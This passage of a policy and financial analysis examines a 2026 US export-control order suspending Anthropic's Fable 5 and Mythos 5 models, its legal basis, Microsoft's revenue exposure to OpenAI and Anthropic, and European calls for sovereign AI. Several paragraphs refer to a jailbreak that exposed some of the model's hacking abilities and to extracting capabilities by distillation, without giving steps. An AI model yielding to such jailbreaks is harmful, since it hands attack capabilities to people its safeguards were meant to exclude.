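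Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was judging Amazon's own findings rather than Anthropic's summary of them.

The administration's case is mostly about Anthropic's attitude. Sacks wrote that officials had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware. A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there had been a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the model or paused access. None of these statements included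 technical evidence that outsiders could check.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the most formal account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view fairly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness supposedly justified the order. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and only the evaluation would show whether these did.

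The technical dispute may be narrower than it sounds. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic's tests don't contradict this, because the official was describing the full ability of the model underneath Fable 5, while Anthropic tested only the abilities the jailbreak had exposed. The two sides disagree on whether the jailbreak could unlock the rest. Sacks asserted that it did, but the public evidence favours Anthropic on this point.

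Smith's account matches Sacks's on the request and the refusal. Smith did not tell Fortune how he knew. He may have had good information, since Microsoft was one of the first Glasswing partners, or he may have been repeating what Sacks had posted a month earlier. The models were still running almost three hours after the deadline, which supports his account. But "Anthropic said it would not" leaves out how little time and evidence the company says it had.

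Smith's explanation of the motive is more open to doubt. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also thought the reach to foreigners was "most likely an artifact of the only legal tool immediately available". The 1 p.m. demand that Anthropic take the models down altogether fits this reading. Yet the NSA reportedly wanted export controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak, when officials were worried about a foreign firm's access. At least some officials seem to have wanted the controls in order to limit foreign access.

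Others suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. Rozenshtein recorded that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, according to Fortune (2026), and nobody has produced a document showing one.

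### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's main legal weakness is that people who use Fable 5 never receive its weights, the trained parameters that would let them run a copy. The order could apply to ordinary users only if getting an answer from the model counted as a "release" of technology.

BIS had taken the opposite view of similar services for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

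The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer then runs in a machine-readable form called object code. An expert can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. The comparison suggests that laborious extraction shouldn't count for AI models either.

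Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law.

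Rozenshtein makes a better argument for the government. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and they define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use such items. An answer that helps someone build an attack could therefore itself be a controlled export. He called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's wording made this argument harder to use, because it restricted the two models without identifying particular outputs or the controlled items they would help produce. The argument also justifies blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking every answer. Rozenshtein noted that to defend a complete ban, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

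The order's scope was also a problem, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries and the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad scope, though it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

The procedure was also doubtful. The four House members asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the July hearing that no other agencies had conducted a review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. His answer is more convincing for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, than for the emerging-technology power that Lutnick had also cited.

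Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export attorney Dilyn Loveless set out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason to control the model itself, but it does not show that someone who uses the model has received it.

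One customer, Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to strike down the order, which it said exceeded the 2018 Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

On these arguments, the ban on ordinary users would probably have failed in a full hearing. The order was easier to defend where it covered foreign employees who handled the weights, because giving someone the weights does hand over the technology. Getting the ban suspended quickly was less certain, since judges are often reluctant to suspend a national security measure before they have heard the whole case. Smith's account might have hurt the government in court, because if officials meant to take the model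 away from Americans too, they were using an export law to stop domestic sales.

### Whether the government had another tool

Officials had no proper tool for what Smith says they wanted, because no statute let an agency order an American company to stop selling an AI model to other Americans. The export control had that effect only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A developer that sold only to a small number of vetted American customers could have kept serving most of them after receiving the same letter.

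If the aim was to keep the models away from foreigners, officials had other options, though each had problems:

- **A public export control.** Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. This would apply to all developers and could state the technical threshold openly, which would answer part of Smith's complaint about hidden rules. It would also take longer, and it would leave open whether using a model is an export.
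- **Sanctions.** The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so remote use is less of an obstacle there. But the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this route even weaker.
- **Rules on foreign technology.** Executive Order 13873, an older order on threats to American information technology, was written to deal with imports, and Anthropic was selling an American product.

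The administration had used another power against Anthropic that year. In February and March it designated the company a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. These measures could hurt Anthropic's sales but could not take a model off the public market. In August a federal judge ruled against them, Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began its assessment of the government's evidence with "The record is slim" in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending at the time.

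Officials could also have used the export control more carefully by naming the countries they were worried about, giving Anthropic a few days to set up checks, or exempting its staff and the organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence. Lutnick granted those exemptions two weeks later under the same legal powers, so he could presumably have included them on June 12. The lack of a better tool does not explain why he left them out, unless the purpose was a complete shutdown.

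Smith's claim is therefore right about the law, but it overstates how helpless the government was, because the administration had chosen some of the limits on its options. It had disclaimed any licensing power ten days before the letter, and Just Security wrote that Commerce "may have no options other than" private, one-off directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. In May 2025, the administration had also dropped a Biden-era export rule covering model weights, though keeping it would have made little difference in June because Fable 5's weights never left the servers.

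Kessler did not share Smith's view that the government lacked the tools it needed. He told the hearing he expected more rules on frontier models, but when a Republican member pressed him about rulemaking at BIS, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

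## What Microsoft earns from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own models

Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the government restrained in June 2026. It also rents computing power to them, sells their models to its own customers and builds those models into products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. A blocked or delayed model can cost Microsoft money in any of these ways. The sums differ enormously, and a short delay would affect some of the largest the least.

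### The OpenAI agreements of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. For several years, OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's servers, and a business that wanted those models through a cloud platform had to buy them from Microsoft. OpenAI can now also run its models on other companies' servers and sell them through other cloud platforms.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from Google's cloud, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). On October 28, it restructured itself as a for-profit company and renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. Under the new contract, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer OpenAI new computing capacity before any competitor could, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). In November, OpenAI signed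 a $38 billion deal with Amazon's AWS.

Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the models lasted six months longer. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS became the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* cites a March Financial Times report that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over that deal. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on April 27.

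Several of the older terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined milestone at which an AI system would rival or exceed human intelligence. The April amendment removed that condition.

| Term | October 28, 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
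| Where OpenAI can sell | API access only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support it |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Due on OpenAI products that Microsoft resold | None |

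Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models. During the GPT-5.6 preview in June, some of the trusted partners used the models through Amazon's Bedrock, so when the government holds back an OpenAI model, Amazon loses sales too. *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it resells. Microsoft now keeps more of each sale, so each sale that a delay prevents costs it more than before.

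Microsoft praised the amendment's "greater predictability" when announcing it. The old revenue share would have ended on a date nobody could forecast, while the new one ends in 2030. Ten weeks later, Smith was asking the government for similar predictability, so his complaint about planning at least matches what Microsoft had just negotiated in private.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for the fiscal year to June 2026. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI through Azure services and the revenue share, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. That was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue for the year.

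In the next quarter, Microsoft brought in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of the total. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft made less than that from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices. At that rate, OpenAI would bring in about $40 billion a year for the company.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business alone is much larger, at around 70% according to an analysis reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft (2026) gave investors a broader measure on its July 29 earnings call, saying that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. The two figures are compatible because "Microsoft Cloud" also includes ordinary business software such as Microsoft 365.

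Contracts for future years tie the companies more closely. Microsoft's backlog of work that customers have signed up for but it has not yet delivered, which accountants call the remaining performance obligation, was $625 billion at the end of 2025. Foley reports that 45% of that came from OpenAI. By the end of September 2026 the total had grown to $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

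The 45% figure for OpenAI's share of the backlog is probably out of date. In July, Microsoft reported that the backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least 32% of the June total, and more if it already had a sizeable backlog a year earlier. If OpenAI's contracts had stayed at their December value of about $281 billion, its share in June would have been 41%. A range of roughly a third to two-fifths seems reasonable, though it is estimated from rounded figures.

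### What a delayed launch costs

A two-week delay such as the one for GPT-5.6 affects these sources of income differently.

Microsoft's most direct loss is in resale, because Azure customers cannot buy the new model until it launches. Most of them keep using an older model in the meantime, so Microsoft loses only the additional spending the new one would have attracted.

Microsoft's income from computing power is less sensitive to launch delays. OpenAI still needs servers to train models and run the ones already on sale, and its $250 billion commitment extends over years. A two-week delay would hardly change that total, but a long series of blocked launches might, because OpenAI has to earn the money before it can pay Microsoft. It already owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

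Microsoft's revenue share depends on OpenAI's sales. A source told CNBC that the rate is 20%, according to Quartz, so a delay that cost OpenAI $100 million in sales would reduce Microsoft's payment by $20 million. Because the companies have capped the total, Microsoft would still receive that money later if OpenAI reached the cap before 2030 despite the delay. Otherwise, Microsoft would lose the $20 million. The companies did not publish the cap, so an outsider cannot tell which would happen.

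Microsoft's results show no obvious damage from either of June's interventions. The quarter to June 30 included more than two weeks of the Fable 5 shutdown and the first days of the GPT-5.6 preview, and Microsoft still exceeded its own expectations for revenue. In the following quarter Azure grew 48%, up from 41% in the previous fiscal year. These results suggest that the immediate cost of the delays was small, though not necessarily zero, since a company with $90 billion of quarterly revenue could easily absorb a loss of tens of millions of dollars without anyone outside noticing. They also suggest that Microsoft had more reason to worry about the next intervention than about those in June.

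### The value of the OpenAI stake

Microsoft has put roughly $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 27% of the company, a stake worth about $135 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for OpenAI.

If a government order led investors to value OpenAI 10% lower, the company's implied value would fall by $50 billion and Microsoft's 27% stake would lose $13.5 billion. That loss would be about a tenth of Microsoft's $133.7 billion profit in fiscal 2026, but less than 0.4% of its stock market value at the end of 2025. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and nothing suggests that the GPT-5.6 preview had an effect of this size.

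CentrumXP's account of the 2026 annual report values Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at $135 billion, but it repeats figures from October 2025. These predate Amazon's agreement to invest up to $50 billion in the company. Issuing new shares usually reduces existing owners' percentages, and Microsoft's stake in October would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's then recent funding rounds. The current percentage may well be below 27%, and OpenAI's total value may have changed too. Each $100 billion change in that total changes the value of a 27% stake by $27 billion.

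The $13.5 billion paper loss would also not appear in Microsoft's accounts, because Microsoft uses the equity method for this investment. It records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, along with some gains or losses when its percentage stake changes, but does not revalue the stake when investors value OpenAI differently. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists all the company's equity-method investments at a combined book value of $12.0 billion, less than a tenth of what the OpenAI stake was supposedly worth. The $6.5 billion net gain that Microsoft recorded on OpenAI for the year came mainly from the restructuring.

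A fall in OpenAI's value would reduce Microsoft's reported profit only if OpenAI's losses grew or Microsoft decided that the investment had permanently lost value. It would still matter to shareholders, who can work out what Microsoft's stake is worth.

### Anthropic as investment, customer and supplier

Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic is newer and much smaller. In a joint announcement with the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft also promised to keep offering Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in its Copilot products. David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, "which arguably is the industry leader now".

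Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake for the quarter to June 2026, the same quarter in which the government took Anthropic's newest product off the market. The gain is weak evidence that the shutdown did no harm. Microsoft values many shares that have no market price at what it paid for them, and adjusts that value when someone pays a different price for similar shares. If it treats its Anthropic stake this way, the gain probably reflects what investors paid in a funding round, and any effect of the June shutdown would show up only when someone next bought shares.

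Microsoft sold Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure where customers choose and run AI models. Foundry customers lost access to the model in the June shutdown. Unlike customers who bought directly from Anthropic, they had no date for its return.

The harm to customers depended on how much they had built in three days. A company that had only tried the model could go back to an older Claude or switch to one of OpenAI's models. One that had moved a working system to Fable 5 had to undo the change over a weekend, then decide whether to trust the model when it returned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that Foundry had 100,000 customers and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. He did not break these figures down by model, so the cost of losing one model for a few weeks is unknown.

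Some of those customers use models from several suppliers. The clothing company Levi Strauss uses both OpenAI and Anthropic models on Foundry for more than 1,000 specialised AI agents. Nadella said the number of Foundry customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of 2026. For these customers, losing Fable 5 was an inconvenience, and much of their spending would have stayed with Microsoft whichever model they switched to.

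Microsoft was also a user, as one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, and the shutdown of Mythos 5 applied to partners too. Sales figures do not include this loss of access. If Microsoft's engineers were relying on the model to find flaws in Windows or Azure, they had to use something else for at least two weeks.

Microsoft has less money at stake with Anthropic than with OpenAI, since Anthropic's $30 billion Azure commitment is less than an eighth of OpenAI's $250 billion. But the Fable 5 case was worse for Microsoft as a seller, because Foundry's customers lost a product they were already using, whereas OpenAI's partners and customers were waiting for a new one.

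### Microsoft's own models and government testing

Microsoft also develops its own models under the name MAI, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. Nadella told investors in July that the company had announced more than a dozen new MAI models, including MAI Thinking 1, its first model designed to reason through a problem in steps. Microsoft says one of the smaller models, MAI-Code-1-Flash, does the most common Excel tasks about as well as GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost.

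These models protect Microsoft against the loss of a supplier. Less than a month after the Fable 5 controls ended, Nadella described a system that keeps the surrounding software, the customer's data and the record of earlier work separate from any one model. He said this also gave customers "business continuity and resilience because every model is substitutable". If a model suddenly becomes unavailable, a customer who has bought this system can replace it with another, quite possibly one of Microsoft's own.

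"Comparable quality" on common Excel tasks does not help a company whose work needs the strongest model available. Nadella said that developers using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, still had "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic". Microsoft can handle routine work without a frontier model but would struggle to replace one for the hardest tasks.

Microsoft's security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, could bring the company under the government's review. Nadella said that the model performs better than "the much larger Mythos model" at half the cost when it runs inside a system of several cooperating agents. He did not name the test, and the result is for the whole system, so it does not show that the model alone is as capable as Mythos. But a Microsoft product's status as a covered frontier model could depend on whether officials test a model's hacking ability by itself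 or together with the software that directs it. Microsoft therefore has its own reason to want to know how the classified benchmark works.

In 2026 Microsoft also agreed to let the government test its models, so Smith's call for an assessment before release was a demand on Microsoft as well as on other companies. But agreeing to a test is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to obey the result. We would learn more about how far Microsoft's support for assessment goes if one of its models failed a test.

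### How each interest bears on clearer rules

Microsoft's building programme gives it a strong reason to want predictable rules. It spent $41 billion on capital investment in the June quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The original cost of its servers, network equipment and software rose from $133 billion to $216 billion in a year. Processors lose value even when idle, and Microsoft has to order machines long before it knows which models customers will want to run. If officials block one model, Microsoft can limit the damage by moving machines to another. It has less protection against a system in which officials might hold back several leading models at once for unpredictable periods.

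A steady supply of models also matters to Microsoft because it sells other companies' models under its own contracts. Customers will complain to Microsoft when one becomes unavailable, even if the government and the developer made the decision. The risk of losing access to a model affects its sales abroad too, where customers may have no say in American policy.

Microsoft has a financial interest in several AI labs, so it has reason to want them treated equally. A company that depended entirely on OpenAI could benefit from a lenient review of OpenAI and a harsh one of Anthropic. Microsoft earns far more from OpenAI, but it has invested in both companies and sells both companies' models, so a published standard that applies to everyone suits it better than a series of private negotiations. Amazon has also invested in both developers and sells their models through its cloud business.

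Clear rules could still be bad for Microsoft. The 90-day limit in the rejected draft of the executive order was clear, but it could have delayed GPT-5.6 far longer than the 13-day preview did. Microsoft has a financial interest in rules that are both predictable and quick, and Smith's remark that the government should avoid being heavy-handed is consistent with that interest.

Microsoft's commercial interests favour the complete rules Smith asked for much less. Such rules might give the government the direct power over domestic sales that it lacked in June, and its next order could stop Azure from selling a model to anyone in the country. When Smith said that the government was right to act but lacked a suitable tool, he was arguing for a power that could reduce Microsoft's sales. He may have calculated that an occasional lawful withdrawal would do less harm than an improvised one, but short-term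 profit is a weaker explanation for this part of his argument.

Although Microsoft profits when models stay available, it also has reasons to prefer the current rules. It could gain when officials block a competitor in which it has no comparable stake, such as Google. Even the shutdown of Mythos 5 may have helped it sell security tools built on its own models, although it lost money on Anthropic's products at the same time. The less customers trust any one model to stay available, the more they gain from a service that promises to swap one model for another, which Microsoft can sell them.

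Publishing the framework would remove the advantage over uninvited competitors that Microsoft gained at the August 4 meeting. The charge of regulatory capture is based on this kind of advantage. But secrecy also hurts Microsoft, because it cannot use a confidential document to reassure a customer who asks whether a model will still be available next year. Whether the advantage outweighs the harm depends on what officials told the company, which is not public.

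On balance, Microsoft's interests favour rules that are public, quick and the same for everyone. The company had more reason to favour publication in July, when it had no private knowledge of a finished framework to protect. Smith's defence of the government's action against Fable 5 went against Microsoft's immediate interest, since the company sold the model and owned part of its developer. He may have been sincere, or he may equally have been cautious because Microsoft needs good relations with the officials who will review its next model. The contracts and accounts are consistent with both explanations.

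## Foreign customers and the fear of being cut off

Being able to switch between models protects a customer when one developer fails, but it helps much less when Washington orders the cutoff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all American and subject to the same export law, so a letter to one company threatened the foreign sales of every American AI company. A bank in Frankfurt that lost Fable 5 on June 12 could turn to OpenAI, but two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next models too.

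It also worked against the administration's own trade policy, which aims to get other countries to adopt American AI systems, chips and standards. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration had badly damaged this strategy. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, had already heard foreign diplomats complain that Project Glasswing at first admitted only American organisations.

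### What foreign politicians said after June 12

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded two days after the letter, saying that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). A former central banker, he compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

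British and French politicians were more alarmed, and *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Anyone who had started using the model did lose access, but few hospitals can have come to depend on it within three days of its launch. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's own approach to regulation, which he thought put safety ahead of building competitive AI.

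Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Another French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the world's oil. Christakis adds in *The Anthropic episode* that the far-right leader Jordan Bardella urged support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony". With an election approaching, they all had reason to sound tough, but their agreement is still notable because they are rivals who agree on little else.

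Many of them called for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's control over the models it uses and the machines they run on. Europe is far from having that control. Nolan cites official EU figures showing that the bloc relies on outsiders for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Models from Mistral, Europe's strongest AI developer, lag behind the American ones.

Kerry and colleagues at two think tanks concluded earlier in 2026 that no country, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone. Most of the proposals that followed the shutdown stopped short of complete independence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested building smaller models that need less computing power. In India, supporters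 of a national effort proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

### Policies that followed, and one that came first

*Dependence Day* (2026), an official text written in response to the shutdown, was published by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, three days after the letter. It describes the shutdown as a further step towards making it normal for countries to cut off foreign services, and proposes ways to increase Europe's digital autonomy. The council also thought that Washington's claim to early access to new models resembled the Chinese approach, in which the state asserts control over technology. The note is advice and does not commit any ministry to changing supplier.

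The European Commission published the EU's much larger sovereignty package on June 3, nine days before the letter, so it was not a response to the shutdown. The package is meant to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade and to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded a group that promotes European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. The danger for Microsoft is that people like Caffarra could use the shutdown to get that 10% raised.

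Meanwhile, the EU still wanted the American models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic, and that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those without access.

Businesses were less eager to buy European than politicians were. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reported that companies warned isolation would make them less efficient. Azure's faster growth in the quarter after the shutdown is consistent with this, but that figure is worldwide, so Azure could still have lost business in Europe.

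### Whether Europe misread the order

In one of his two answers to foreign customers, Smith told Nolan that people had misread the order as an attempt to cut off foreigners, when officials wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone. Marc Benioff of Salesforce had taken the same view at the Geneva summit a few hours earlier. He also had a commercial reason to calm Europeans, since Salesforce (2026) had announced that week that it planned to invest $1 billion in Switzerland over five years.

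Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble with no obvious stake in American cloud sales, reached the same conclusion and argued it more carefully. He pointed out that the officials' first request would have cut off Americans too, and wrote that this would be a strange way to single out Europe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* also considers it plausible that Washington wanted the model blocked for everyone.

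That is probably right about the main motive, though some officials had wanted to limit foreign access before anyone reported the jailbreak. But it is less reassuring than Smith and Benioff suggest. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive as naming "any foreign national", and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A cloud company knows much more about its business customers, including where they are based, and could have come closer to obeying the same directive by cutting off only foreigners. Europeans may have misjudged what officials intended in June, but they were right that such a directive could cut them off.

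Christakis himself criticised the wording because it sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It barred a French or British specialist defending a hospital network from using the models, but not an American criminal. He also accepted that one government had withdrawn a model from the whole world at short notice. A foreign customer who needs the model loses it whatever the officials intended.

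### Microsoft's sales and promises abroad

Smith's second answer conceded that foreign buyers had a reason to worry. He said they would not buy American services without "certainty of supply", and that it was up to Washington and the technology companies to address this. He called the solution "technology assurance" and said it had to include access to both markets and supply, but did not explain how it would work. Including both suggests a bargain in which Americans guarantee the service and foreign governments keep their markets open. That would suit Microsoft, which faces European rules that favour local suppliers.

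In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $161.0 billion of its $331.8 billion in revenue, or 48.5%, from customers outside the United States. The foreign total includes Windows, Office and Xbox as well as cloud services, and some sales to multinational customers are counted in the country where Microsoft bills them. Its accounts do not list Europe separately. If foreign customers moved 1% of their Microsoft spending elsewhere, the company would lose about $1.6 billion in annual revenue.

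Microsoft has also invested too much abroad to leave easily. Its long-lived assets outside the United States, which include data centres, grew from $115 billion to $175 billion in two years.

Microsoft was trying to reassure Europeans long before the shutdown. At the end of April 2025, amid tension over American tariffs, Smith gave a speech in Brussels at an event run by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He promised that if any government ordered Microsoft to stop operating its European data centres, the company would go to court and "take every legal avenue" to fight the order. If it lost, European partners could keep services running with a backup copy of Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland. He thought such an order was extremely unlikely and said nobody in Washington was discussing one.

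A year later, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the company had put the court pledge into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. They also reported a partnership with the German firm Delos Cloud to keep services running in a crisis. Smith had presented the commitments as applying to all European customers, but he offered the contractual version only to governments and the Commission, so private companies have less to rely on.

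None of these measures would have kept Fable 5 available. The government gave its order to Anthropic, and Microsoft's European data centres kept running without the model. The Swiss backup holds Microsoft's own code, so it would not help with another developer's model. If the order were an export control, the backup might not even protect Microsoft's own services, because American export law also covers re-exports and some transfers within a foreign country, so officials could forbid the European partners to use the copy. Going to court would also take time, and the June controls lasted only 18 days.

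Microsoft also sells "sovereign cloud" products, which give customers more control over where their data is and who runs the service. They offer different kinds of protection:

- **Data controls.** Microsoft stores and processes European customers' data in Europe. Under a system called Data Guardian, staff living in Europe must approve and monitor any remote access by its engineers, according to Microsoft. This protects privacy but does nothing to keep a model available.
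- **Clouds run by local partners.** The Stack names Bleu in France, a venture of Capgemini and Orange, and Delos in Germany, which belongs to the software company SAP. Local staff run Microsoft's technology, so the service could presumably survive for a while without Microsoft's help.
- **Local AI models.** Customers can run some models on their own machines, even with no outside connection. Nobody can switch these off remotely, but Fable 5 could not be one of them because Anthropic does not give customers a copy.

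A European buyer can therefore get good protection against a shutdown by accepting a weaker model. Microsoft cannot offer the same protection for the strongest American models, because such protection depends on their developers and the US government. This gives Smith's call for better rules a clear commercial purpose.

### Whether published rules would reassure a foreign buyer

Published rules would help foreign customers prepare. If a hospital in Lyon knew which abilities could lead to a model's withdrawal, it could avoid building an essential system on a model that was close to having them, or keep an older model ready. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. The American review uses a classified threshold. RUSI recommends publishing the criteria for triggering a review and for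 treating an organisation as a trusted partner.

But a public rule can still be bad for foreign customers. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era export rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, openly sorted countries into tiers. AI Frontiers notes that it put western European countries in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. Buyers in the second tier knew their status and had more reason to look for another supplier. The rule was so short-lived that even the countries it favoured could not have planned around it for long.

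Kerry draws a similar lesson from 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden leaked secret files about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, and technology companies began reporting how many requests for data they received. Kerry thinks transparency is essential to trust, but he admits that distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

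American companies still came to dominate Europe's cloud market, and Microsoft's foreign revenue has grown by a third in the past two years. Customers evidently buy from suppliers they do not fully trust when the alternatives are worse. Smith's warning that people "will not buy" without certainty of supply is therefore too strong as a general prediction about sales. It is more convincing for governments, hospitals and defence companies, which may accept a weaker product to avoid being cut off.

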